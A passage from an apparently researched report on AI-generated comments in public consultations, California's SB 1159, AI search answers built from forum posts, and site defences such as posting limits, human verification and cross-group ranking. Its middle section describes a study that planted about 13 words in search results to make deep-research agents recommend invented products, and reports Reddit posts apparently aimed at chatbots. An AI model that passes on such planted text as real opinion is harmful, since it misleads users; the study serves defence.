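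### Generated text that real people submitted

In 2019, Weiss's GPT-2 test showed that generated comments could enter an official consultation. By 2026, Philip Morris was openly helping people write comments for a public consultation on the European Commission's revision of its tobacco rules. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026), the company put up posters in tobacco shops with a code that customers could scan. The code opened a tool that asked multiple-choice questions and offered to write a first-person text, which the customer could send to the Commission.

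The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) reports that the tool gave users eleven "important aspects" to choose from, only one of which supported stricter rules. At least 50 of the resulting texts also contained objections to regulation that their senders had never picked. The committee campaigns against the tobacco industry, but it attributes these findings to an investigation by the Dutch journalists of Pointer and the broadcaster NOS.

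The journalists ran about 65,000 responses from 15 countries through Pangram, the commercial detector that did well on short reviews in Jabarian and Imas's tests. DutchNews reports that about 30% appeared to be AI-written, while the committee gives 22,500 responses, or 35%. Either figure is much stronger evidence of generated text in a consultation than the British case provides. Some people will have used an ordinary chatbot to write their own response, so neither figure measures the company's campaign.

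Pangram may also have missed at least 140 generated responses. It flagged 71% of the 786 Dutch responses, or about 558, but DutchNews reports that customers in the Netherlands sent more than 700 texts from the company's tool. Some customers may have edited the text enough to make it look human.

Torbidoni (2026) reports in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* that the company replied that users "retained full control over their contributions". This is a serious defence, because a smoker who dislikes the new rules and finds official forms difficult has as much right to respond as anybody else. But a customer who cares mainly about the price of nicotine pouches may end up sending arguments about flavourings and advertising too. If so, the Commission knows that the person took part, but can't tell which arguments they agree with. The rewriting tools that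 Tsirtsis and colleagues tested raise the same problem.

The industry as a whole may have sent more of these texts. In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, a motion in the Dutch parliament, Synhaeve (2026) says that British American Tobacco used a similar tool. DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules* reports that the Dutch advertising watchdog has reprimanded Philip Morris over its campaign, but for breaking the ban on tobacco advertising. The Commission has said it will take AI campaigns into account when it weighs the responses. It is unclear how it could do that fairly, since discounting every flagged response would also discount the views of people who meant what they sent.

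### California's SB 1159

California's legislature responded to the South Coast emails with a law called SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It had passed without a single vote against it in either chamber, as LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) carries the final text, which has three main parts:

- AI systems, autonomous agents and robots do not count as a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's main laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking and environmental review.
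- Nobody may knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being submitted information to a government agency or otherwise dealt with it.
- People may still use AI for their own dealings with government, as long as the volume and frequency are reasonably consistent with ordinary human participation.

The last two parts were late additions, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended in June in *SB 1159* (2026). Two civil liberties groups had already objected that the bill would make it harder to take part in government without doing much about fraud. The final text addresses the concern about participation fairly well, since a nurse who asks a model to phrase an honest account could still send it to a regulator.

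The second objection is stronger, because the ban on false representation covers only people who use AI. The law defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A program that inserts names into a template probably doesn't do that. Suppose each of the four campaigns had taken place in California with the new law in force.

| Consultation | What the software did | Would the ban on faking participation apply? |
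|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | Submitted template comments under borrowed or invented names | Probably not, because templates are not AI |
| South Coast | Delivered emails, some of them disputed | Only if somebody knowingly used AI to fake a person's participation |
| UK vaping | Ticked boxes and submitted forms | Probably not, if it was a simple script |
| EU tobacco | Wrote text from customers' answers | Probably not, because the customers chose to take part |

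If Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not cover the campaign that prompted it, even if some of the emails were forged. Prosecutors would have to rely on other laws, such as those against identity theft. The law's definition of a "person" may be more useful because it gives agencies a reason to disregard submissions from bots, though agencies would still have to identify those submissions.

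The law offers limited help with that. Agencies may use the free detection tools that large AI developers must provide under an earlier California law. According to the committee's analysis, those tools cover audio, images and video. They might expose a fake speaker at an online hearing but don't help with written comments.

The legislature also seems to have relied on an overstated account of the South Coast case. The bill's author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, cited at least 20,000 comments "generated by AI", but the newspaper he cited had reported that they came through an AI-powered platform and that the use of AI was unclear. As with the British bots, the technology drew attention away from the more basic question of whether the named people had agreed.

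### Grouping comments by argument

Officials can also make fake comments less rewarding by listing the distinct arguments and answering each one once. A thousand copies of an argument then carry no more weight than a single copy. In the Mill Street thread, the hostile comments would reduce to two concerns, one about shopkeepers and one about cost, and several comments give no reason. Officials would list the question about parking permits as a separate point.

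In its vaping consultation, the UK government used software to group individuals' written answers to each question by the words they had in common. At least two officials then looked at each group's characteristic words and some representative quotations, and decided what theme the group expressed. One answer could belong to several themes. Staff sorted organisations' answers by hand.

The method works equally well on human-written and generated text, so officials don't need to tell them apart. It is also fairer to people who use AI to find a good argument. The committee's analysis of SB 1159 mentions Objector, a British service that scans planning applications, looks for grounds for objection and writes the letter. If the letter identifies a real breach of planning policy, the council ought to consider that breach, but it needs to do so only once, even if fifty neighbours send similar letters.

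Grouping software that looks for common words may overlook a point that only one person makes, even if it is the most useful comment in the file. An attacker could also generate hundreds of different arguments, each of which takes an official time to answer. And some comments matter because of who wrote them. A doctor's report of harm to patients, for example, is evidence only if a real doctor wrote it, so officials would still have to verify the claims they intend to rely on.

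Governments that group responses by argument also tend to count them. The UK government judged the strength of a theme among organisations by how often it came up, and it published percentages for every multiple-choice question. The bots targeted one of those percentages, which grouping arguments does not protect. An open form is a poor way to measure opinion even without bots, because people choose whether to respond. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals who answered the vaping consultation but 26% of the population. A government that wants to know how many people support a measure would do better to survey a sample it selects itself, since an attacker can't join that sample by filling in a form.

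## Effects on search, AI answers and trust

Officials running a consultation can read the comments directly, but most people who look something up see a search result or an AI-written answer and may never open the comment thread behind it.

### From a thread to an answer

A search engine copies public threads into an index and lists the ones that match a query, each with a short extract called a snippet. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how chatbots that can search the web produce an answer. Software finds pages that match the user's question and adds their text to the model's instructions, and the model writes an answer based on them. The user then reads one answer instead of comparing several pages. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* reports that in a February 2026 survey, 60% of US adults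 said they read the AI summaries above search results at least sometimes.

AI answers draw a lot of their material from forums. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) refer to an industry analysis of more than four billion citations, in which ChatGPT, Google's AI summaries and the search tool Perplexity cited Reddit more than any other site. The best-known failure happened without an attacker, when Google's summaries recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because of an 11-year-old joke on Reddit.

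Suppose a new resident asks a chatbot whether locals want Mill Street closed to cars on Saturdays. The newspaper's thread may be the only place anyone has discussed it. An accurate summary would say that most commenters oppose the plan, since 12 of the 16 do. Someone reading the thread might notice that ten of the comments arrived in one evening, but a one-paragraph answer will probably leave out the times and names, so the newcomer has even less chance of spotting the campaign.

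### Thirteen words in a search result

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech tested how easily a short piece of user-written text gets into AI answers. They used three openly available deep-research agents, programs that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and how to cancel a broadband contract. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, and the same few pages kept turning up for differently worded questions.

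The researchers used software to intercept the search results on the way to each system and add about 13 words to one of them, promoting a product or business that doesn't exist. They posted nothing online. The invented name appeared in a report only when the search had returned the altered result, so any mention of it must have come from the added words.

| System | Runs in which the search returned the altered result | Reports naming the invented product, in those runs | Reports naming it, in all runs |
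|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract comes from the middle column. The last column better reflects what a user would experience, because a user doesn't know which pages the search will return.

In one example, the added text recommended an imaginary Mexican restaurant in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended", citing a Reddit thread, which made one invented recommendation sound like the view of many diners. An attacker trying to change perceived public opinion may therefore need far fewer comments to influence an AI answer than to dominate a thread.

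The main test assumes that the planted words appear in the snippet, and they made up about a third of the altered snippet. A real comment near the bottom of a long thread might not appear in the snippet at all. A second test therefore added a longer passage, about 130 words, to the end of complete Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic. The passage was less than 4% of the text the systems retrieved, but 18–31% of all reports still named the invented product.

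The attack's success varied a lot by topic. Even when a system received the altered result, it named an invented cryptocurrency investment at most 30% of the time, and STORM never did. Searches about weight-loss supplements returned so few user-written pages that there was almost nothing for the attack to alter. Zhang and colleagues later ran 460 questions adapted from posts on supplement forums through Co-STORM, and it recommended a non-existent compound in 46 of its reports (10%).

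The researchers chose topics where people want advice from other people and where manipulation could be profitable, so these rates don't apply to searches in general. All three systems also used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A current model might give less weight to a lone recommendation, but the experiment didn't test one.

Zhang and colleagues did not attack ChatGPT or Google's AI search, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* connects their result to both. Such an attack would have required posting false recommendations on the live web, which they considered unethical. They counted the sources that two commercial systems cited for the same questions. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research, a Google product, but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI's Deep Research. Commercial products probably differ widely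 in how exposed they are to such attacks, although a system can also use a page without citing it.

An AI search company could block user-written pages. When the researchers did this with Co-STORM, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but they suspect the score barely reflects what such pages add, which is often first-hand experience. Checking the wording of snippets worked poorly, as the detector Binoculars had an AUC of only 0.65 at separating altered snippets from ordinary ones. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that moderators face the same difficulty, because a planted restaurant tip looks just like a real one and a food forum can't reasonably ban tips.

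### Peptide sellers on r/biohackers

r/biohackers, a Reddit forum for people who experiment on their own health, has reported a similar real-world case. The forum has roughly 830,000 members, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. In late May 2026, its moderators announced that they would no longer allow new standalone posts about peptides or hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and companies sell some of them for uses that regulators haven't approved.

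404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* quotes the moderators' reason: "companies are using us for AEO". AEO stands for AI-engine optimisation, which means placing material where chatbots are likely to find it. The moderators also blamed the extra posts on a surge of interest in peptides and growing use of AI by the forum's members.

The restriction and the moderators' explanation are on record, but claims about who wrote the posts rest mostly on inference. One moderator told reporters that spotting these posts had largely become "pattern recognition" and that moderators had to avoid punishing genuine users, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search*.

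The moderators gave 404 Media one example, a thread that appeared to come from an ordinary person worried about cholesterol. It included screenshots from an app that tracks peptide doses. After several people had replied, the author added a link to the app, saying that people kept asking about it. The moderators believe that the app's makers started the thread and used bots to write some of the replies. The late link looks like marketing, but an enthusiastic customer could have done the same. It is also unclear from the thread whether its author wanted to influence chatbots or only to sell the app to readers.

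It is even less certain that any chatbot's answers changed. Nobody appears to have compared answers about peptides from before and after the posts. Yet the OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states as fact that the campaign "distorts AI-generated answers". The entry's text is labelled as AI-generated. This automated summary seems to have presented the moderators' suspicion as an established result, and people who search for the case may find the summary first.

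A Reddit spokesperson told 404 Media that the company has 20 years of experience removing manipulated content, and that such marketing can backfire when users notice it. Even if Reddit is right, the forum's members are already worse off, because the restriction also stops people with honest questions about peptides from starting a thread.

### How much of the web a model wrote

Besides planted comments, businesses and individuals also use models to write whole web pages. Researchers have measured these pages much more thoroughly than comments.

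Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, estimated that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Their monthly samples came from the Internet Archive's saved copies of web pages and covered August 2022 to May 2025. They corrected for the archive's tendency to save popular sites more often. They took the longest paragraph from the oldest saved copy of each page, discarded it if it had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English, and ran the remaining paragraphs through the AI-text detector Pangram.

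The check of Pangram's accuracy used only 20 human and 20 generated texts at each length, too few to rule out a false positive rate of 10%. The samples provide better evidence, because Pangram flagged almost nothing from the months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't be wrongly flagging many ordinary web pages. People may have started to write more like chatbots since then, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from about zero to 35%.

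The flagged pages were much more cheerful, with an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 out of 1, compared with 0.34 for the others. They were also 33% more similar to each other in meaning, though the researchers found no significant loss of variety in writing style. Part of the difference in tone may come from what people use models for, since sales pages tend to be cheerful even when people write them.

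When human fact-checkers looked up claims from the sampled pages, the proportion they could refute did not rise with the share of generated text. Yet about 75% of the American adults surveyed agreed that they were seeing false information more often as AI content spread. The published shares who agreed, disagreed and were neutral add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong.

A modest rise in errors would be hard to detect with this test because the sample was small. Fifty fact-checkers each checked five articles, which is fewer than eight articles for each month of the study, and each article supplied at most five claims. If 5% of claims were false, a typical month would contain about two false ones, but chance alone could easily make that none or four. The test is still evidence that false claims have not become several times more common.

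Two later studies sampled both old and new web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that 24% of pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found only 10% in a July 2026 sample of English pages from the same archive.

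Both teams used a free version of Pangram, but Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages it flagged, while Visokay and colleagues adjusted for its mistakes, including generated pages it missed, and weighted their sample to match the whole archive. These adjustments probably account for much of the difference between their figures. If so, estimates of the true figure depend heavily on how often the detector misses generated pages. Language can't explain the difference, because Visokay and colleagues found more generated text on English pages than on others.

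Visokay and colleagues estimate that generated text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links to them, such as small local businesses' sites, but on 11.6% of pages from the best-connected sites. Search engines tend to favour well-connected sites, so the average search result probably contains less generated text than the average page. This may be less true of searches about a local dispute, which have fewer well-connected sites to draw on.

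### Why comments may differ from pages

These figures don't directly apply to comments. Dolezal and colleagues used the oldest saved copy of each page, which the archive may have made before anyone had commented. They then kept only the longest paragraph. Their 100-word minimum would also exclude every hostile comment quoted from Mill Street and nearly all of those the Philippine marketing firm generated.

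The tone may not carry over either, because someone injecting a sentiment chooses the tone. Without instructions about tone, a model tends to write cheerfully. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a modest shift of this kind, in which petitions became more positive after a site gave its users an AI writing tool.

Reviews moved the opposite way from web pages. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. They looked at the week after OpenAI released a model or cut its prices, and compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a real transaction or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. They didn't try to detect generated text.

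After these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models drove the change. Price cuts had little effect, which fits the earlier calculation that text was already a small part of an attacker's costs. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using the models to attack competitors. They also point out that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, which would leave fake complaints over-represented among the remaining reviews.

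The timing is suggestive, but there were only ten dates, and one of the new models listed can't write text. An honest customer might also use a new model to phrase a complaint. The method can't estimate what share of reviews a model wrote, and the changes in ratings were small.

The best measurement of generated forum comments covers Reddit. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran a detector over comments posted in 51 large forums from 2022 to 2024. Generated text was marginal overall. The highest monthly share of comments in any forum was 8.5%, on r/teenagers in February 2023. On r/politics, where an attacker might have more reason to inject a sentiment, the share never exceeded 1.3%.

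But La Cava and colleagues counted a comment as generated only if it had at least 250 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and the detector was nearly certain. The length rule alone removed about three quarters of the 38 million comments they had collected. They set these limits to avoid false accusations and describe the result as very conservative. It is good evidence that models weren't writing most of the long comments on Reddit by the end of 2024. It doesn't measure how many short comments were generated, then or now, and a sentiment campaign would mostly use short comments.

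### People distrust the web and still ask Reddit

Surveys strongly suggest that people have become suspicious of online content. In January 2026, the polling company Public First questioned 2,004 British adults for *The Inhuman Internet* (2026). 59% said AI had made them less confident that online news, reviews or advice were genuine, and 40% said they were using some services less because bots and AI content had damaged them. Tools for Humanity, which sells a system for proving that a user is human, paid for the poll. The questions also named AI as the cause, which probably encouraged people to blame it.

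In a 2025 poll by Talker Research, Americans believed on average that only 41% of what they saw online was accurate and made by a human. In another poll a year later, they estimated on average that 55% of their interactions on the internet were with AI, as Columbia Gorge News reports. Nobody has measured the true figure, but the estimates of AI's share of web pages and long Reddit comments are all much lower.

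These polls cover the internet in general, or reviews and advice together, so they measure trust in commenters only indirectly. The answers also depend on what people have noticed. In the British poll, 61% of those aged 65 and over said AI content had never fooled them, compared with 11% of those aged 18 to 24, yet the older group was less confident of recognising it. Some older people see less AI content, but others may have been fooled without realising it.

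People still ask strangers for advice despite their distrust. PPC Land's *Half of US shoppers fact check AI on Reddit before buying* (2026) reports that about half of 13,956 Americans surveyed in May 2026 checked AI product recommendations on Reddit before buying. Reddit paid for the survey, and everyone in it used social media, language models and shopping sites every month, so the figure for all shoppers is probably lower. Still, the result fits the Reuters Institute's finding that about a fifth of people would look at comments to check suspect news.

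Checking an AI answer on Reddit works only if the answer came from somewhere else. If a chatbot recommends a blender because of one planted Reddit comment, a careful shopper who checks Reddit can find the same comment and conclude that two sources agree. Zhang and colleagues found that user-written pages often recur across related searches, so this could happen quite easily. The shopper would do better to look at who wrote the comment and whether anyone replied, but most people probably won't take the time to do this for a blender.

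### Whether people find fewer right answers

No published study appears to have measured whether generated comments make people less likely to find correct information. Dolezal and colleagues checked whether pages were accurate, and Zhang and colleagues checked what AI systems wrote, but neither team gave people a question and scored their answers. Measuring how much people trust the internet would not fill this gap, because someone who distrusts it can still find the right answer there.

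An experiment could do this without posting anything online. Researchers would give people questions with known answers and let them use a search engine or a chatbot. For half the participants, software like that of Zhang and colleagues would add generated comments to the results. The researchers could then compare how many questions each group answered correctly and how confident each group was. To study a dispute like the one over Mill Street, they would also need a proper opinion poll from the town to know what residents really thought.

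People who are already suspicious could end up better or worse informed. Someone who used to accept the first forum answer may be right more often now that they check an official source. But people who have given up on forums lose what only other users know, even if nobody has deceived them. The 40% of British adults who use some services less could include many people of both kinds, and a poll about trust doesn't show how many there are of each.

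An experiment would also need to record how long people took, because they may still get the right answer even when reliable information has become harder to find. For example, someone may have to read six threads to settle a question that used to take two.

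## What sites have tried besides filtering text

Readers can do little about planted comments, but the sites that host them control who may post, how often, and which comments appear first. Such rules can work as well on a two-word comment as on a long one because they don't depend on the wording. LessWrong, Reddit, X and Digg have all tried rules of this kind since 2025, but none of the announcements and reports about them includes before-and-after figures on fake comments.

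### Posting limits and fees

A posting limit caps how many comments an account can submit in a given period. The accounts defending Konstantin Rudnev had instructions to post 20 times a day, so under a limit of five a day the campaign would have needed four times as many accounts. At ten cents per account, the three extra accounts would have cost 30 cents for each one it already had. A limit also does nothing about the Mill Street comments if each came from a different account. Among honest users, it mostly restrains the few who write most comments, including anyone who spends an evening answering questions about something they witnessed.

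Boran (2026), in *Forget AI slop. We're entering our generative smog era*, wants platforms to set default limits on "industrial-scale posting". Boran argues that generating a post now takes little effort, while reading one takes as long as ever. That is a good reason to make posting harder, but Boran cites no trial of such a limit.

LessWrong used to ask people who used AI for writing assistance to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. At that rate, fifty comments of 22 words each would take at least 22 minutes. Moderators can't see how long anyone spent, so this guideline could restrain only people who meant to follow it.

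Payment is easier to check. If a site charged $5 to open an account, posting the 21 comments that overturn the earlier 100-comment thread from separate accounts would cost about $107 instead of $2.10. But the hundred honest commenters would pay $500 in total, and the resident whose only comment was a question about parking permits would probably not have posted it. A refundable deposit would be fairer, though anyone moderators mistook for a fake commenter would lose the deposit as well as their comments.

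PC Gamer (2026) reports that Digg, a link-sharing site that relaunched in 2025, charged for early access for several months before opening to everyone in January 2026. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said that spammers appeared immediately after the opening. The fee may have incidentally kept them out until then, but a small closed site is also a less attractive target, and Mezzell did not say how many spammers there were before or after the opening.

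### Account age and reputation

Some sites restrict new accounts until they reach a certain age, which makes an attacker plan ahead. After bot farms began using a privacy setting to hide their posting histories, a Reddit moderator proposed limiting the setting to accounts at least a year old to "increase the $ cost of bot farming" (PPC Land, 2026).

A minimum account age raises an attacker's costs more when the site finds more of the fake accounts while they wait to qualify. If the site removes a fifth of them every month, about 7% survive a year, so at ten cents per account, each survivor costs the attacker about $1.46. If the site finds none, the attacker only has to wait or buy old accounts from a supplier. An age rule would also shut out residents who joined the local forum because of the plan for Mill Street.

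A site with a reputation system decides how much to trust an account by its record instead of its age. On LessWrong, users earn points called karma from other people's votes, and established users can publish without review. An attacker can build up such a record by having fake accounts vote for one another. LessWrong also found that even a genuine record was an imperfect guide to how people used language models.

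*New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, the forum's announcement of its current policy, appeared by March 2026. It admits that moderators had enforced the old rules "very inconsistently" on existing users. One moderator added that high-karma users also misjudged whether they could stand behind model-written text, though less often than newcomers did. Under the new policy, software rejects posts that score too high on a text detector, whoever posts them. The moderators were also lowering the threshold.

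One site lets authors publish a model's text only in a block labelled with the model's name. The rule covers text that a model wrote or substantially edited, even if a person revised it afterwards. It exempts text that a model only lightly edited and facts that the author found with a model's help. The moderators' reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks, and an author who didn't write a sentence may be unable to defend it.

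Honest users objected to the labeling rule. Neel Nanda, for example, dictates rough drafts, has Google's Gemini turn them into prose in a similar voice, and edits the result. Nanda thought the rule would have required labels on several popular posts, which readers might then have skipped as machine-made rubbish. Moderators answered that light editing of a dictated draft was fine, and that those posts had scored 0.0 on the detector. One also offered to check heavily edited pieces before publication and waive the label if the author stood behind them.

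That reply helps established authors more than a stranger with one thing to report. The nurse who asks a model to phrase an honest account would probably have to label it or ask for permission. The policy also relies on software that works much better on long posts than on short comments, and the announced switch to automatic rejection covers posts. The moderators gave no figures on how many posts the software rejected or whether discussion improved.

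### Checks that an account belongs to a person

In 2025, after the covert experiment on r/ChangeMyView, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, promised to find out whether users were human. Social Media Today quotes him as saying that Reddit would never want to know "your name or who you are". Under the plan that followed in March 2026, permitted bots get an [App] label, and only accounts that look automated have to show that a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Huffman expected such prompts to be rare, and that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

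The least demanding check that a user is human relies on a passkey, a secret key stored on a phone or computer. The device signs a request from the site after someone scans a fingerprint or face or enters a PIN. This suggests that a person was present, but the same person can repeat the check for other accounts, so the Zurich researchers could have passed it for all 34 of theirs.

Reddit is also considering credentials that limit each person to one account. Huffman's example was World ID, from Tools for Humanity, the company that paid for the British poll on trust. A credential of this kind can work without giving the site a name:

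1. The issuer checks that the person has not enrolled before, for instance by scanning an iris. It then adds a code to a public list, and the person's phone keeps the secret that matches it.
2. When the person joins a site, the phone proves that its secret matches some code on the list, without revealing which one. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
3. The phone also calculates a tag from the secret and the site's name, using a function that nobody can practically run backwards.

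A person always produces the same tag on a given site, so the site can refuse them a second account. Their tag is different on another site, so the two sites can't use it to link the accounts. Under this system, the Zurich team would have needed credentials from 34 people.

Reddit's third option is to have an outside company check a user's government ID. Huffman called this the least private method and said Reddit would use it only where the law required it.

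Reports of the announcement don't include how many accounts Reddit has checked or how many failed. According to those reports, Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, but PPC Land corrected its article to explain that this was a long-standing rate, not a result of the new plan. Removal counts are also a poor measure of success because they rise when more bots arrive.

None of these checks stops a verified person from posting generated comments. Huffman chose not to restrict AI-written text across Reddit, describing it as "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)", though individual communities can set their own rules. His choice is reasonable if the main danger is one person posing as fifty, since a one-person credential addresses that. The passkeys that Reddit has started with do not address it.

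### Countries on X profiles

In November 2025, X added an "About this account" page, which informs readers rather than restricting accounts. It shows the country or region where an account is based, when it joined, and how often its username has changed. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), X's head of product, Nikita Bier, presented the feature as a way of "securing the integrity of the global town square".

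Showing account locations on X exposed some misleading accounts almost at once. Axios (2025) reported that several accounts posing as women who supported Donald Trump were based in Thailand, and that an Ivanka Trump fan page seemed to have a connection to Nigeria. Several of the Thai accounts soon disappeared. These individual cases can't show what share of political accounts were misleading or whether that share fell. X also warns that travel can affect the location shown.

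A country label can't expose a domestic campaign, and the ten accounts on Mill Street could all have been in the right country. Readers also have to open a profile and tap the signup date to see the label, which few people skimming replies are likely to do. A year later, Cyabra still classed up to a quarter of replies in parts of Georgia's race for governor as inauthentic. The labels therefore didn't solve the problem, but there is no comparable figure from before them to show whether they reduced it.

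### Anonymity and rented accounts

Disclosure can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Human Rights Watch warns in *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) that X's location labels put privacy at risk and could expose users to transnational repression, in which governments pursue their critics abroad. To reduce these risks, X offered people in countries that punish speech a setting that replaces the country with a wider region, according to Bier's launch post, which LatestLY reproduces.

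Showing an account's region instead of its country protects a dissident only if the region is large enough to hide in. It also makes some impostors harder to spot. Readers could still tell that someone posting from Thailand was not a Texan, but they might not notice if that person claimed to live in a neighbouring country.

A stronger response is to verify that users are people without requiring their names. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* (2026), Huffman says he wants to confirm that there is a person behind an account without learning who it is. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* also reports a promise that the outside company will not learn anyone's Reddit username. If the system works as described, a nurse could prove that they are a person and still criticise a hospital anonymously.

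People who need anonymity still have to trust those promises. Several Reddit users said they would quit over any compulsory identity check, however well designed. Others feared being misidentified. One had lost her Instagram account after its software misclassified her as a bot, and she could not recover it even by sending videos of herself. Reddit also plans to use other users' accusations to help decide whom to check, so opponents could report people with unpopular views to trigger a check.

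Even a perfect check confirms only that some person enrolled, and that person may rent the account to somebody else. The ten-cent phone verifications described earlier are already a market in rented checks. Defenders of one-person credentials can reply that a vendor needs a different person for each iris scan, while a bank of SIM cards can verify many accounts. A seller also risks being permanently shut out of a site that bans their tag. But the many people who never meant to use the site would lose nothing from a ban.

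An attack would therefore probably cost more but remain affordable. At $5 per rented credential, the 21 comments in the small thread would cost $105. The 4,600 comments needed to even out a thread like ABS-CBN's, if it split 60 to 40, would cost $23,000. A credential that also proved local residence would protect Mill Street better, since the attacker would have to find renters in the town, but it would reveal more about every honest user.

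### Ranking by agreement across groups

A site can also accept that some votes are fake and limit their effect. Most sites rank comments by adding up votes, so the side with more accounts wins. A site can instead favour comments that people on both sides of a dispute approve of.

Suppose 60 people who support the Mill Street plan and 40 who oppose it vote on two comments. Two supporters and 35 opponents approve "Just leave the street alone", while 30 supporters and 20 opponents approve the question about parking permits. An attacker then adds 50 fake accounts that approve only the first comment. A simple rule would score each comment by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less.

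| Method | "Just leave the street alone" | Parking question |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes before the attack | 37 | 50 |
| Total votes after the attack | 87 | 50 |
| Lower approval rate before the attack | 3% | 50% |
| Lower approval rate, fakes classed as opponents | 3% | 22% |
| Lower approval rate, fakes classed as supporters | 47% | 27% |

The attack works under the new rule only if the site mistakes the fake accounts for supporters of the plan. The accounts would first have to build a record of voting like supporters, which would help the other side for a while.

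X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, the short explanations that volunteers attach to misleading posts. The system doesn't ask raters for their politics. It infers each rater's position from past ratings, using a formula that X has published:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

A simplified case, without the first two terms and with two camps at +1 and −1, shows why this resists flooding. If the +1 camp rates a note 1 and the other camp rates it 0, a quality of 0.5 and a position of 0.5 fit the ratings. The same values fit whether the +1 camp has ten members or a thousand, so extra votes from that camp raise the note's average rating but not its quality score. A note that both camps rate 1 gets a quality of 1.

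The Community Notes method is much easier to apply to notes than to comments. Volunteers rate notes for helpfulness, but people often vote for comments because they agree with them, and most comments in a small thread get few votes. The method's record on notes therefore doesn't show how well it would protect a comment section.

The ranking could also hurt honest users. A shopkeeper who explains in detail why Saturday trade would suffer may win approval only from opponents of the plan, and so rank below a bland remark that nobody minds. The ranking can move the injected comments down the page, but anyone who counts the opinions in the whole thread will still misjudge what the town thinks.

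### Closing a discussion or moving it behind a login

A site can stop a discussion when nothing else seems to work. Besides the restriction on r/biohackers, Boran describes how r/programming, a Reddit forum for software developers, temporarily banned everything to do with language models. Its moderators cited repetitive posts and falling quality. Boran doesn't report whether quality recovered.

Digg shut down in March 2026, two months after it opened to the public. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* quotes Mezzell's letter to users, which says Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors' tools, without success. Spammers had noticed that links from Digg still helped pages rise in Google's results, so they had a reason to post there even if no member read their posts.

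Bots were not the only cause of Digg's failure. Reuters reported that Digg had also failed to build a product that enough people wanted, against bigger rivals. A post from Digg's account, quoted by the Daily Dot, gave that reason for the job cuts. The letter doesn't give the total number of accounts, so the share that Digg banned is unknown. Digg had also planned to combine "multiple verification cues" and perhaps to ask for proof that people owned the products they discussed, but it is unclear how much of this it used. Its failure shows that bots can overrun a new site quickly, but is weak evidence against strict checks that users are human.

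In a less drastic step, Huffman announced in October 2026 that Reddit would become "a primarily logged-in experience". *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026) lists the reasons as a better experience for users, more advertising income, safety regulation and protection from scraping, the automated copying of pages. Commenting already requires an account, so the change mainly affects readers and does little to stop anyone injecting comments.

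Nearly 59% of Reddit's daily users were logged out in the third quarter of 2026, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*. Fischer (2026), in *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*, quotes the company's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, as saying that logged-in users engage about five times as much. On those figures, logged-out visitors supply only about 22% of the engagement. Reddit can therefore lose many of them without losing much engagement, even though they include people who came only to look something up.

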